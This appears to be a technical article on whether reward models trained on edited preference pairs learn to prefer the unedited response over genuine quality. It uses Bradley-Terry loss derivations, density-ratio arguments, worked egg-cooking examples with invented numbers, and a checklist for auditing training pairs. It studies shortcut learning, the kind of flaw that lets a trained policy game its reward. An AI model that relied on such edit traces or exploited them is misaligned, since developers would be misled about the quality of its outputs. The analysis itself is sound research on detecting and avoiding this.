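# Do reward models learn to prefer the unedited response? How the shortcut arises in edited preference pairs and how to test for it

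## What the hypothesis says and how edited preference pairs are made

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade text. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate answers. The reward model itself is trained on preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. People can supply the label by reading both responses. Developers can also get a labeled pair without this comparison by having a person or a program edit a response that a chatbot has already written. The original is labeled better if the edit makes the response worse, and the edited version is labeled better if the edit improves it.

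When preference pairs are made by editing a response to make it worse, the better response in every pair is also the unedited one. A reward model could therefore get every pair right by recognising unedited text, without assessing quality. Whether reward models do this is mostly an open question. The closest direct evidence comes from work on image captions by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Much of the rest is evidence by analogy, from reward models that favour long or flattering answers.

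### The policy, the reward model and the loss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard training procedure in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Developers may also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-N sampling, which means drawing N responses from it for each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

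Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. They then need a rule that connects scores to labels, and the usual one is the model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

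$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelled outcome. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the winner has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores 2 points higher, its probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13, while if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, usually in a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

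Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 means little by itself. The loss depends only on the label and the two scores, not on why the winner was preferred. The reward model can therefore lower it by using any feature that separates winners from losers in the training pairs.

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call a feature a shortcut if it correlates with the labels but isn't what people wanted. Their examples are length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, or readiness to agree with the user. A reward model that relies on a shortcut does well on pairs like its training pairs and much worse on pairs where the feature no longer matches the label. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) saw something similar at Nvidia when they compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.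 The smaller models tended to score responses more on style than on overall quality, and the policies trained against them had larger drops in performance when the evaluation corrected for style. Neither group studied editing, so their findings show only that a reward model could plausibly learn to rely on signs of it.

### Why developers edit responses, and four answers about an egg

Li and colleagues say they do without human labels because labels cost money and annotators disagree with each other. Their program builds 22,000 caption pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

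Developers commonly sample several responses and have a scoring model rank them. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two responses in a pair may be about equally good, and that the scoring model may put them in the wrong order. When one response is made by editing the other, the developer decides in advance which should rank higher and knows where they differ. A developer who wants to train a reward model to judge numerical accuracy, for example, can change the numbers.

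Take a user who asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The policy answers, and editors then produce three more versions:

- Original response: "Boil the egg for 10 to 12 minutes."
- Corrupted response: "Boil the egg for 2 to 3 minutes."
- Enhanced response: "Boil the egg for 10 to 12 minutes, then cool it in ice water so that it stops cooking."
- Sham edit: "Leave the egg in boiling water for between 10 and 12 minutes."

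The original response is the text as the policy wrote it. A corrupted response is a version that an editor deliberately made worse, and it is labeled the loser. An enhanced response is a version that an editor deliberately made better, and it is labeled the winner. A sham edit goes through the same process as a corruption or an enhancement but doesn't change the quality. It serves the same purpose as sham surgery in a medical trial, where control patients get the incision without the treatment.

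An edit trace is anything an edit leaves in a response other than the intended change in quality. For example, the enhanced egg answer is more than twice as long as the original, and the sham edit is worded a little more stiffly. Either difference could reveal that the response was edited. The pair type specifies which versions are compared: original against corrupted, original against enhanced, original against sham edit, or two responses of the same origin, such as two fresh samples from the policy.

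The label is reliable only when the original is right. If the policy itself had written "2 to 3 minutes", an editor told to change the numbers might have corrected the answer, and the label would then mark the wrong answer as the better one. Li and colleagues allow for this in a simplified mathematical model, where an edit always makes a correct response incorrect and an incorrect response correct. In that model, the trained reward model still ranks the correct version higher as long as more than half of the originals are correct.

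### Ways of making the pairs

The simplest editor is a short script. Li and colleagues use one to edit captions that people wrote for web images. It swaps a colour, number, size or spatial word, for example changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence". Other operations replace the end of a caption with the end of another, reorder the sentences and drop about 30% of them, or substitute the caption of a different image. Word swaps keep the length the same, but captions given another caption's ending are 18% shorter on average, and reordered ones are 31% shorter. Even a script that uses no language model can therefore make edited captions recognisable by their length.

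In these pairs, a person wrote the winner and the policy wrote neither response, so they don't quite match the situation the hypothesis describes. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues came closer by using the policy's own caption as the winner and a perturbed copy of it as the loser.

A script can change a colour word but can't write a convincing flaw into an argument, so developers use language models for that. Rao and colleagues take good answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many different models, and prompt the policy to write a specified kind of error into each: a factual or arithmetical mistake, a break in the logic, or an invented fact. They label the unedited answer as preferred without using a scoring model.

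In SeaPO's pairs, other models wrote the originals and the policy wrote the changes, so the policy's style appears in the rejected response. When a developer instead has an outside model corrupt the policy's own output, the policy's style appears in the preferred response. A reward model that had learned to recognise the policy's writing would score it lower after training on the first kind of pair and higher after training on the second.

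Rao and colleagues used their data to train a policy directly with KTO, which learns from responses marked as good or bad, instead of training a reward model. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average across seven benchmark scores from 64.3 to 70.2, while the same training on ordinary UltraFeedback responses raised it to 65.7. The result suggests that answers with planted errors can be useful training data, but it doesn't show what a reward model would learn from them.

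Language models also write errors for tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a response, a checklist of criteria and a question about an image, and had it rewrite the response to be wrong but plausible. They told the model to make the result still look like natural model output, which amounts to asking for an edit without traces. The labels took some extra work, because two other models then reviewed each rewrite and simple programs removed any that contained the right answer by accident.

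Unlike the pairwise scorers described above, the reward model under test checks one response at a time against the checklist. On 250 of these rewrites, it gave undeserved credit 5.6% of the time. This figure measures how easily wrong answers fool the model. The test can't show whether the model prefers unedited text, because it included no edits that left the answer right.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling strong models to produce subtly wrong answers, but report that this did not work. Instead, they had a language model rewrite each prompt into a closely related one whose correct answer would resemble a correct answer to the real prompt but be wrong for it. A stronger model's answer to the altered prompt became the loser, and a weaker model's answer to the real prompt became the winner. In the egg example, the altered prompt might ask about a runny yolk, and the loser would be a fluent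 answer that correctly recommends six minutes for it.

Neither response in such a pair is an edit of the other, so there is no original to recognise, but the two responses do come from different models. Wang and colleagues deliberately had the stronger model write the rejected response, reasoning that the pairs would otherwise be too easy for the reward model. They chose two successive releases of DeepSeek-V3, which presumably kept the difference in style small.

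Two more methods produce pairs in which the original is the rejected response. A language model can rewrite a response to raise one chosen attribute, such as accuracy or clarity, in one version and lower it in another. Or a human expert can improve a model's draft by hand.

| Method | Who wrote the winner | Who wrote the loser | What differs besides quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script edits a human text (Li and colleagues, main method) | A person | The same person, with a script's changes | Little after a word swap; length after splicing or reordering; possibly how natural the wording is |
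| Script edits the policy's text (Li and colleagues, side experiment) | The policy | The policy, with a script's changes | The same as for a human text |
| Language model plants an error (Rao and colleagues) | Models other than the policy | Those models, with the policy as editor | Wording, length, and the author of the changed passages |
| Language model writes a wrong but plausible version (Yu and colleagues, for testing only) | A language model; its response counts as the sound version | Another writer's pass over that response, by a language model | Wording, possibly length, and the author of the changed passages |
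| Altered prompt (Wang and colleagues) | A weaker model answering the real prompt | A stronger model answering a different prompt | Author, wording and length throughout |
| One attribute moved up or down | The policy, when the rewrite is worse; the editing model, when it is better | The editing model, when the rewrite is worse; the policy, when it is better | The editing model's wording, often length |
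| Expert edits a draft | A model, with a person's changes | The model alone | Human phrasing, often length |

In pairs made by the script or by planting errors, the unedited text is always the preferred response. Editing an attribute in both directions at least partly breaks the link between being unedited and being preferred. In pairs made from expert edits, the edited text is preferred instead.

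### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that a reward model trained on edited pairs learns an original-response shortcut, meaning that it scores a response higher because the response looks unedited, regardless of quality. This is hard to establish because several other explanations fit the same training data. Suppose a developer trains a reward model only on the policy's responses and versions of them corrupted by a separate language model. The reward model learns to score the originals higher. It could be doing so by measuring quality, by detecting that language model's editing habits, by favouring text that the policy was likely to write, or by identifying the policy as the author.

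All of these put the original egg answer above the corrupted one. They part ways over the other two answers, assuming that the same editor wrote those as well:

| What the score depends on | Expected order of the four egg answers |
|---|---|
| Quality | Enhanced; then original and sham edit level; then corrupted |
| Looking unedited (the original-response shortcut) | Original; then the other three level |
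| Traces of one particular editor | Original; then the others, lowest where the traces are thickest |
| Likelihood under the policy | Original usually first; then the others, by how probable their wording is |
| Author | Original; then corrupted, enhanced and sham edit, by how much of the text the editor wrote |

The sham edit contributes most to separating quality from the other explanations. A reward model that scores responses on quality should not score "leave the egg in boiling water for between 10 and 12 minutes" below the original, but under every other explanation it normally would. The four answers alone are not enough to tell those other explanations apart.

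A reward model that has learned one editor's habits should stop penalising edits when a different editor makes them. If the first editor often writes "between 10 and 12", the reward model might also mark down an original in which the policy happened to use that phrase. A full original-response shortcut would carry over from one editor to another, but this ability is more general, and training on a corruption set made by a single editor does not particularly favour learning it.

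The likelihood explanation relies on the fact that originals are sampled from the policy. They therefore tend to consist of words to which the policy assigns high probability, while an edit often adds something the policy would have been less likely to write. For example, a policy with accurate cooking knowledge will assign low probability to "2 to 3 minutes". The prediction for the enhanced answer is less certain. Every added word lowers the total probability of a text, which counts against the longer answer. But if the reward model has learned something closer to the average probability per word, and the policy often mentions ice water anyway, the enhanced answer might not score any lower. Unedited responses would also score lower if the policy wrote them in an unusual way.

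There is some evidence that likelihood alone can separate originals from edits. Li and colleagues compared captions with edited copies that were still true. A judge that used only a language model's likelihood, with no reward training, favoured the original 91% of the time. The reward models they had trained on corrupted captions did not show that preference, so those models had not simply learned to rely on likelihood, even though it was available as a signal.

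Under the author explanation, the reward model learns to prefer the policy's style. It would therefore rank the corrupted egg answer, which undercooks the egg but changes only two numbers in the policy's sentence, above the sham edit, which gives good advice but rewrites nearly all of the policy's wording. It would also mark down a response that another model wrote from scratch, even though nobody had edited it. When a script corrupts responses one word at a time, the two responses in a pair share almost all of their text, so the reward model has little difference in style to learn from.

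Reward models can learn to recognize authors when authorship predicts which response is preferred. Li and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs in which a human caption beat the policy's caption for the same image. On Multimodal RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for grading reward models, it ranked the better response first only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They think it had probably learned to tell human writing from model writing, and that this often led it to favor the worse response on a benchmark where models wrote both. The training pairs compared different authors and contained no edits, so the result supports the author explanation and bears on the original-response shortcut only by analogy.

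A reward model may also do several of these things at once. Suppose its score is roughly the sum of a quality term and a bonus for looking unedited. The enhanced egg answer can still score higher if adding the ice water raises the quality term by more than the bonus. The reward model can therefore rank a single pair correctly even though the bonus affects its scores. Knowing the size of the bonus is more useful than knowing whether the reward model "has" the shortcut.

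### Which mixtures of pairs would favour the original

Training a reward model only on corruption pairs rewards a preference for the original. Training it only on enhancement pairs rewards a preference for the edited version, since that version always wins and a model that favours edited text makes no mistakes. A model trained this way might score the sham edit above the original just because it was edited.

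The effect of a mixture is easy to calculate for a deliberately blind reward model, one that can see whether a response is an original but nothing else about it. Let $a$ be the bonus that it gives to originals, and let $p$ be the share of corruption pairs, with enhancement pairs making up the rest. The average Bradley-Terry loss and its minimum are

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = p\,\log(1+e^{-a}) + (1-p)\,\log(1+e^{a}), \qquad a^{*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

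With equal numbers of corruption and enhancement pairs, the best bonus is zero, and knowing which response is the original does not reduce the loss. With 80% corruption pairs, the best bonus is about 1.39 points, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50. The blind reward model then gets every corruption pair right and every enhancement pair wrong. With only corruption pairs, the bonus would grow without limit, but in practice it grows until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops it.

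Real reward models can use more information than this, so one would rank the original above both of its edited versions only under narrower conditions. Corruption pairs would have to outnumber enhancement pairs. The two kinds of edit would have to leave similar traces, so that what the model learned from corruptions also lowered its scores for enhancements. The quality difference would also have to be harder to detect than the traces, because otherwise the model could fit all the pairs by judging quality and reduce the loss further.

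If the enhancements instead have traces of their own, the shortcut is harder to notice. Suppose enhanced answers tend to run longer and corrupted ones tend to contain an out-of-place number or an abrupt phrase. The reward model can then rank enhanced above original and original above corrupted from those traces alone. On held-out pairs from the same editors, it would be as accurate as a reward model that understood the subject.

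## Why training on edited pairs can reward being the original

Unlike the blind reward model, a real one takes the whole text as input and can base its score on anything in it. To see what the Bradley-Terry loss rewards in that case, we can let the model assign any score to any text and work out which scores minimize the average loss.

This calculation has a simple answer if winners and losers are drawn independently. In edited pairs they aren't, because each loser is a rewrite of its winner. The independent case is still a useful starting point because part of its answer also applies to edited pairs.

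### Independent winners and losers

For a fixed prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that a winner is the text $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that a loser is. If all the pairs are corruption pairs, $p$ is the distribution of the policy's responses and $q$ is the distribution of the editor's outputs.

Now take any two texts $a$ and $b$. In the training data $a$ beats $b$ with probability $p(a)q(b)$, and $b$ beats $a$ with probability $p(b)q(a)$. If $\delta = r(a) - r(b)$ is the score difference, these two texts contribute the following to the average loss:

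$$p(a)\,q(b)\,\log(1+e^{-\delta}) + p(b)\,q(a)\,\log(1+e^{\delta})$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(\delta) = \frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b) + p(b)\,q(a)}, \qquad \delta^{*} = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

So the best difference is the one at which the predicted chance that $a$ wins equals the actual frequency. It is also a quantity that depends on $a$ alone minus the same quantity for $b$. One function therefore gives the best difference for every pair of texts at once:

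$$r^{*}(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + C$$

The fraction $p(y)/q(y)$ is a density ratio. It says how much more likely a text is as a winner than as a loser.

Li and colleagues prove this as Proposition 1. Their loss also compares responses to different prompts, so a single constant $C$ covers the whole data set. When both responses in a pair always answer the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the same ratio for a setting without editing, where the winning responses come from a teacher model.

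Suppose the policy and the editor only ever give four answers to the egg question, with these invented frequencies:

| Answer | Share of originals | Share of corruptions | Density ratio | Best score (with $C=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 minutes | 80% | 2% | 40 | 3.69 |
| 30 minutes | 8% | 2% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 8 minutes | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 2 to 3 minutes | 2% | 76% | 0.026 | −3.64 |

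The reward model ranks the right answer first and the answer that leaves the egg raw last, but it gets the middle of the order wrong. It scores the 30-minute answer about two points above the 8-minute one, even though thirty minutes makes the egg rubbery and eight only leaves the yolk slightly soft. This editor usually makes cooking times too short, so an answer with too long a time looks like the policy's own work.

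The formula doesn't measure how bad an error is. Li and colleagues point out that when such a score is used to rank a policy's own samples, a sample ranks higher the less it resembles a perturbation, regardless of how wrong it is. An error lowers the score only if the editor makes it more often than the policy does.

The density ratio also differs from likelihood under the policy, one of the rival explanations. If the policy opens an answer with an odd sentence and the editor leaves it unchanged, that sentence is equally improbable among originals and corruptions, so it cancels out of the ratio, but it would lower a score based on likelihood.

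### Quality and traces in one score

The density ratio can be split into a part for what a response advises and a part for how it is worded. Write $c$ for the content and $t$ for the wording:

$$\log\frac{p(c,t)}{q(c,t)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)} + \log\frac{p(t\mid c)}{q(t\mid c)}$$

The content term is higher for advice that is more common among originals than among edited responses. This is usually good advice if the policy is usually right and the editor works as intended. The wording term is higher for phrasing that is more common among originals than among edited responses with the same content, so it includes any trace that editing leaves in the wording.

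Suppose 90% of originals and 5% of corruptions give a correct cooking time. Correct content then scores $\log 18 + \log 9.5 = 5.14$ points higher than incorrect content. Suppose also that stiff wording appears in 10% of originals and 60% of corruptions, whether or not the cooking time is correct. Plain wording then scores $\log 2.25 + \log 6 = 2.60$ points higher than stiff wording.

The sham-edited egg answer is correct but stiff, so it scores 2.60 points below the original. The reward model would give the original a 93% chance of being better, although both answers have the same content. The sham edit would still score 2.54 points above a plainly worded wrong answer. But if the trace were stronger, with stiff wording in 1% of originals and 90% of corruptions, stiff wording would lower the score by 6.79 points, and the plainly worded wrong answer would score above the sham edit.

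A feature that has no bearing on quality, such as stiffness or length, is often called a nuisance. Li and colleagues credit *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) with a general invariance theorem, which they say gives the coefficient that a nuisance receives in the unrestricted optimum. They say their Proposition 1 restates the theorem for their own loss. In the split above, this coefficient is the wording term, which is zero only if originals and corruptions with the same content show the feature equally often.

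The phrase "with the same content" matters. Li and colleagues give an example with two kinds of content and two lengths:

| | Originals | Corruptions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content A, short | 40% | 10% | +1.39 |
| Content A, long | 10% | 40% | −1.39 |
| Content B, short | 10% | 40% | −1.39 |
| Content B, long | 40% | 10% | +1.39 |

Half of the originals and half of the corruptions are short, so a developer who compared overall lengths would find no difference. The best score still depends on length, because a short answer indicates an original when the content is A and a corruption when the content is B.

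### When the loser is an edit of its own winner

The derivation relied on winners and losers being independent. In real edited pairs they aren't. Let $K(b\mid a)$ be the probability that the editor turns $a$ into $b$. A corruption pair with $a$ as the winner and $b$ as the loser then has probability $p(a)K(b\mid a)$, and the same minimisation gives

$$\delta^{*} = \log\frac{p(a)\,K(b\mid a)}{p(b)\,K(a\mid b)}$$

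If the editor ignored its input and produced $b$ with probability $q(b)$, this would reduce to the density-ratio formula. Otherwise the best margin depends on which texts the editor turns into which, and the overall frequencies $p$ and $q$ aren't enough to determine it.

Li and colleagues work through a case with two possible responses. The policy writes the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the editor always swaps one for the other. If the first response is right and the second is wrong, then 20% of the corruptions are right and 80% are wrong.

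With independent draws, the right response is preferred to the wrong one in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of pairs, and the wrong response is preferred in $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. The remaining pairs compare a text with itself and carry no information. The best margin is $\log 16$, or 2.77 points, which corresponds to 94% confidence that the right response is better. When each original is paired with its own edit, the right response is preferred in 80% of pairs and the wrong one in 20%. The best margin falls to $\log 4$, or 1.39 points, and the confidence to 80%.

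Their own training lies in between. It takes pairs in batches of eight and compares every winner with every loser in the batch, so one comparison in eight sets a winner against its own edit and the other seven set it against somebody else's. Weighting the two cases accordingly gives

$$0.66\,\log(1+e^{-\delta}) + 0.06\,\log(1+e^{\delta}), \qquad \delta^{*} = \log 11 \approx 2.40$$

Even if only one-eighth of the comparisons are paired, the optimum moves away from the density ratio. An ordinary reward model, which compares each original only with its own edit, would have a margin of $\log 4$. This smaller margin is appropriate because the label agrees with correctness exactly 80% of the time in this example, and $\log 4$ is the log-odds of 80%.

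The swap is unusual because it works in both directions. An editor told to make answers worse will turn "10 to 12 minutes" into "2 to 3 minutes" and hardly ever do the reverse. If it never does the reverse, $K(a\mid b)$ and the denominator are both zero, and there is no best margin. The original wins every comparison between these two texts, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at 2 points to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The gradient that widens the margin shrinks at about the same rate but never reaches zero. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the independent case whenever some text can occur only as a winner or only as a loser. Their own data fit this description, and they say that the trained scores depend on the limits of their linear model and a penalty on its weights.

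When edits only go one way, many scoring rules achieve an equally low loss. Suppose no text appears as both an original and a corruption for the same prompt. A reward model can then bring the loss close to zero by scoring every original 0 and every corruption −10, which is the purest form of the original-response shortcut. It can also do so by scoring quality, provided every corruption is worse than its original. Nothing in the training pairs favours scoring quality over the shortcut.

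A reward model that adopts the shortcut is relying on a cue that predicts the chosen response in its training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes something similar in Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public preference data set, where the reward model learned to rely on surface cues that predict the chosen response. The cues in that study didn't come from known edits, so it supports the hypothesis only by analogy.

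When edits run both ways among three or more texts, the best margins for separate pairs may be inconsistent. For example, $a$ might deserve one point over $b$, $b$ one point over $c$, and $a$ nothing over $c$. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't match all three margins, and the scores it learns depend on how often each pair occurs. Similarly, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce human preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution the responses come from. Two developers who apply the same editor to different policies could therefore end up with reward models that score the same text differently.

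### Which feature the margin comes from

If the loss alone doesn't choose between quality and traces, the choice falls to the reward model's form and its training. Li and colleagues can say something exact about this because their reward model is so simple. It is a set of weights $w$ applied to the internal state of a frozen language model. Let $d$ be the winner's internal state minus the loser's. If training also penalises the squared weights with strength $\lambda$, the best weights satisfy (leaving out a scale factor)

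$$w^{*} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-w^{*}\!\cdot d)\; d\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average of the differences between winners and losers. Each difference counts in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong order, so pairs the model already ranks correctly with confidence count for little.

Suppose an internal state has only two features, one for quality and one for looking unedited. Every original scores 1 unit higher than its corruption on quality and 2 units higher on looking unedited, because the trace of editing is easier to see than the drop in quality. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution gives quality a weight of 0.56 and looking unedited a weight of 1.13. An original therefore beats its corruption by 2.8 points, and 2.25 of those come from looking unedited. A sham edit that left the same trace would lose 2.25 points, four times the 0.56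 points lost for a real drop in quality.

Removing the trace from half of the pairs raises the weight on quality to 1.35 and lowers the weight on the trace to 0.65. A sham edit then lowers the score by 1.31 points, slightly less than a real loss of quality does. The weight on quality rises because the pairs without a trace are harder, so they count for more in the average. A penalty for looking edited remains because the trace still predicts the label whenever it is present.

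This is more a guide to real training than a prediction of it. Li and colleagues point out that AdamW, the optimiser they used, generally converges to a different solution. Training most reward models also changes the underlying language model, so the features change too.

A pair in which both responses have the same length leaves the weight on length unchanged rather than pushing it towards zero. Li and colleagues conclude that holding a nuisance variable fixed leaves its coefficient undetermined. In their training, comparisons between captions of different images then set the coefficient. In a reward model fine-tuned from a chatbot, a preference for long answers or for the policy's own phrasing could be left over from earlier training and survive any number of pairs matched on that feature. Hiding an edit trace keeps the reward model from learning the shortcut from the training pairs, but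 it doesn't train the model to ignore edits.

### Mixing corruptions with enhancements

If corruption pairs make up a share $s$ of the data and enhancement pairs the rest, the blind reward model's best bonus for originals is $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. The table adds its accuracy on each kind of pair:

| Share of corruption pairs | Bonus for the original | Accuracy on corruption pairs | Accuracy on enhancement pairs | Overall accuracy |
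|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 100% | 0% | 95% |

If 80% of the pairs are corruption pairs, a model that always prefers the original, regardless of content, is right 80% of the time. A reward model that judged quality with 80% accuracy on both kinds of pair would have the same overall accuracy. Only the separate accuracies for each pair type distinguish the two models.

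Real reward models fall between these two because they detect some differences in quality but not all. The score gap is then the sum of the bonus and the evidence about quality. Suppose a pair contains signs that are three times as common in enhancements as in corruptions. If the two kinds of pair were equally frequent, the reward model should score the edited version higher by $\log 3$, or 1.10 points. With 80% corruption pairs, the original gets a bonus of $\log 4$, or 1.39 points, so it still scores 0.29 higher. The reward model therefore ranks clear improvements correctly and subtle ones incorrectly, which means the bonus does the most harm where quality is hardest to judge.

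An even split removes the head start, but not the separate traces that corruptions and enhancements may carry. If the reward model can see a trace $t$ in the edited version, the best margin for the original is

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} + \log\frac{P(t\mid \text{corruption})}{P(t\mid \text{enhancement})}$$

Suppose an abrupt phrase appears in 90% of corruptions and 20% of enhancements, and the two kinds of pair are equally common. An edited version with the phrase should score $\log 4.5 = 1.50$ points below its original, and one without it should score $\log 8 = 2.08$ points above. This rule again involves no judgment of quality, but it is right on 90% of corruption pairs and 80% of enhancement pairs, so accuracy looks healthy even when measured separately for each kind.

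Balance therefore helps only to the extent that the two kinds of edit look alike. If the abrupt phrase were equally common in both, the second term would be zero and the reward model would have to rely on other features.

### A case in which edits do teach quality

Edits can create shortcuts, but Li and colleagues also argue in favour of editing. They start from the obvious way to avoid edit traces, which is to leave both responses unedited.

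Fan and colleagues cut web documents in two and train a reward model to score the true second half above second halves taken from other documents. Both continuations are unedited, so being unedited doesn't predict which one wins. They also argue that text from the same stream tends to share its topic and style, so the model has to check whether the continuation fits the first half.

In Li and colleagues' example, a reward model trained on independent losers of this kind learns nothing about correctness. Each response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. Which topics are likely depends on the prompt, but the share of correct responses, $h$, is the same for every prompt and topic. Winners come from responses to the prompt in question and losers from responses to prompts in general. The density ratio is then

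$$\log\frac{p(\text{topic}\mid\text{prompt})\times P(\text{correct or not})}{p(\text{topic})\times P(\text{correct or not})} = \log\frac{p(\text{topic}\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\text{topic})}$$

Correctness does not affect the reward model's scores. The model scores a response about eggs above one about bicycles, but it gives a right and a wrong answer about eggs the same score. Li and colleagues trained a model only on captions of other images. It reached 99% accuracy on its training task but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark.

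Now replace the independent losers with edits that keep the topic and flip correctness. The original always gets the winning label, so the correct version wins a share $h$ of the time, and the loss for each topic is

$$h\,\log(1+e^{-\Delta}) + (1-h)\,\log(1+e^{\Delta}), \qquad \Delta^{*} = \log\frac{h}{1-h}$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the correct version minus that of the incorrect one. If 90% of originals are correct, the margin is 2.20 points in favour of the correct version. At 60% it is 0.41, at 50% it is zero, and at 40% the reward model prefers the incorrect version by 0.41. The edits can therefore teach a distinction that the independent losers could not.

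The algebra is the same as in the mixture calculation, where a similar formula gave the size of a shortcut, but the variable has a different meaning. In the mixture, the reward model's only input was whether a response was an original. In this example, its only inputs are the topic and whether the response is correct. The edited version of a wrong answer is identical to an original right answer, so the reward model can't detect edits or learn to reward their absence.

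Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the case against using unedited text as the rejected response is weaker in practice than in the example. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text raised accuracy on RewardBench v2, a benchmark for reward models, by up to 7.7 points on average. Perhaps correctness doesn't cancel out as fully in real documents as in the example, since a wrong step may fit badly with what came before it. The example still shows how editing can provide a quality signal that unedited text from other prompts might lack.

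### What happens when the edit leaves a mark

A small addition to the example brings the shortcut back. Let every edited response carry a visible mark, and let the score be the sum of a quality margin $A$ for being correct and a bonus $B$ for being unmarked. When the original is correct, it leads its edit by $B+A$. When the original is incorrect, it leads by $B-A$. The average loss is

$$h\,\log(1+e^{-(B+A)}) + (1-h)\,\log(1+e^{-(B-A)})$$

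A reward model that judged correctness perfectly and ignored the mark would have $B=0$. With $h = 0.9$, its loss could not fall below 0.33, because one label in ten favours the wrong answer. Making $B$ large enough brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, because the unmarked response wins every time. Wrong originals therefore add to the incentive to learn the shortcut.

As the bonus $B$ grows, the best value of the quality margin $A$ falls from $\log\frac{h}{1-h}$ to only half of that, or from 2.20 to 1.10 points when $h=0.9$. But the training signal for $A$ also fades as $B$ grows, so a reward model that learns to detect the mark early in training may stop improving on quality long before $A$ reaches its best value. Once $B$ is larger than $A$, a wrong original outranks a correct response that carries the mark.

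If some edits lack the mark, their pairs teach the reward model about quality, as in Li and colleagues' version, and $A$ returns to its full 2.20 points at the optimum. The bonus for looking unedited still grows without limit, because the unmarked response always wins in the marked pairs. Adding clean pairs to marked ones can thus make the reward model more accurate on quality without removing the shortcut. Only pairs in which a marked response wins or ties would limit the bonus.

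Whether the reward model learns quality or the shortcut therefore depends mostly on whether it can tell an edited response from an original with the same content. Swapping "red" for "blue" in a caption leaves almost no sign of editing, since plenty of original captions mention something blue. It's less clear that this holds for the egg answers, because a language model that plants an error usually rewrites the words around it, and "2 to 3 minutes" may itself be something the policy would never write.

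That last possibility complicates the distinction between quality and traces of editing. If the policy is almost never wrong about eggs, a wrong cooking time is a sign of editing, and detecting it requires knowledge of how long eggs take to cook. Fan and colleagues cite earlier pretraining work, in which a model learned by distinguishing original text from corrupted text, as evidence that such comparisons carry a reusable signal. Recognising the original can therefore require knowledge of the subject, but this becomes a problem when stiff wording or a change in length reveals the original more easily.

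The policy's accuracy also matters, and it varies by prompt. On easy questions, $h$ is near one, and preferring the original is nearly the same as preferring the correct answer. On questions the policy gets wrong more often than not, $h$ is below one half, and edits that flip correctness would teach the reward model to prefer wrong answers even if the edits left no trace. An editor that only makes responses worse avoids this problem because it turns a wrong answer into a worse one, so the label stays correct. The reward model then learns to rank the policy's mistakes above worse mistakes, but the training data contain no pair in which the policy's mistake loses to the right answer.

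## Checking the pairs before training

The original-response shortcut can lower a reward model's loss only if the training pairs allow it, so a developer can check the pairs before training. The developer first counts how often the original is labeled as preferred, then measures how well features such as length predict the label, and finally tests how much of that prediction depends on edit traces.

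### Counting how often the original wins

Suppose a script and two language models have made 9,000 edited pairs about cooking. All the numbers are invented:

| Editor | Corruption pairs | Enhancement pairs | Original wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Language model A | 6,000 | 500 | 92% |
| Language model B | 0 | 1,500 | 0% |
| All editors | 7,000 | 2,000 | 78% |

Always choosing the original is right for 78% of these pairs. A reward model that can recognise each editor's writing can do better by scoring text from the script and model A lower and text from model B higher. That rule is right for 8,500 pairs, or 94%. Adding 5,000 enhancements from model B would make the original win exactly half the time overall, but the rule would then be right for 96% of pairs, so the original has to win half the time for each editor separately.

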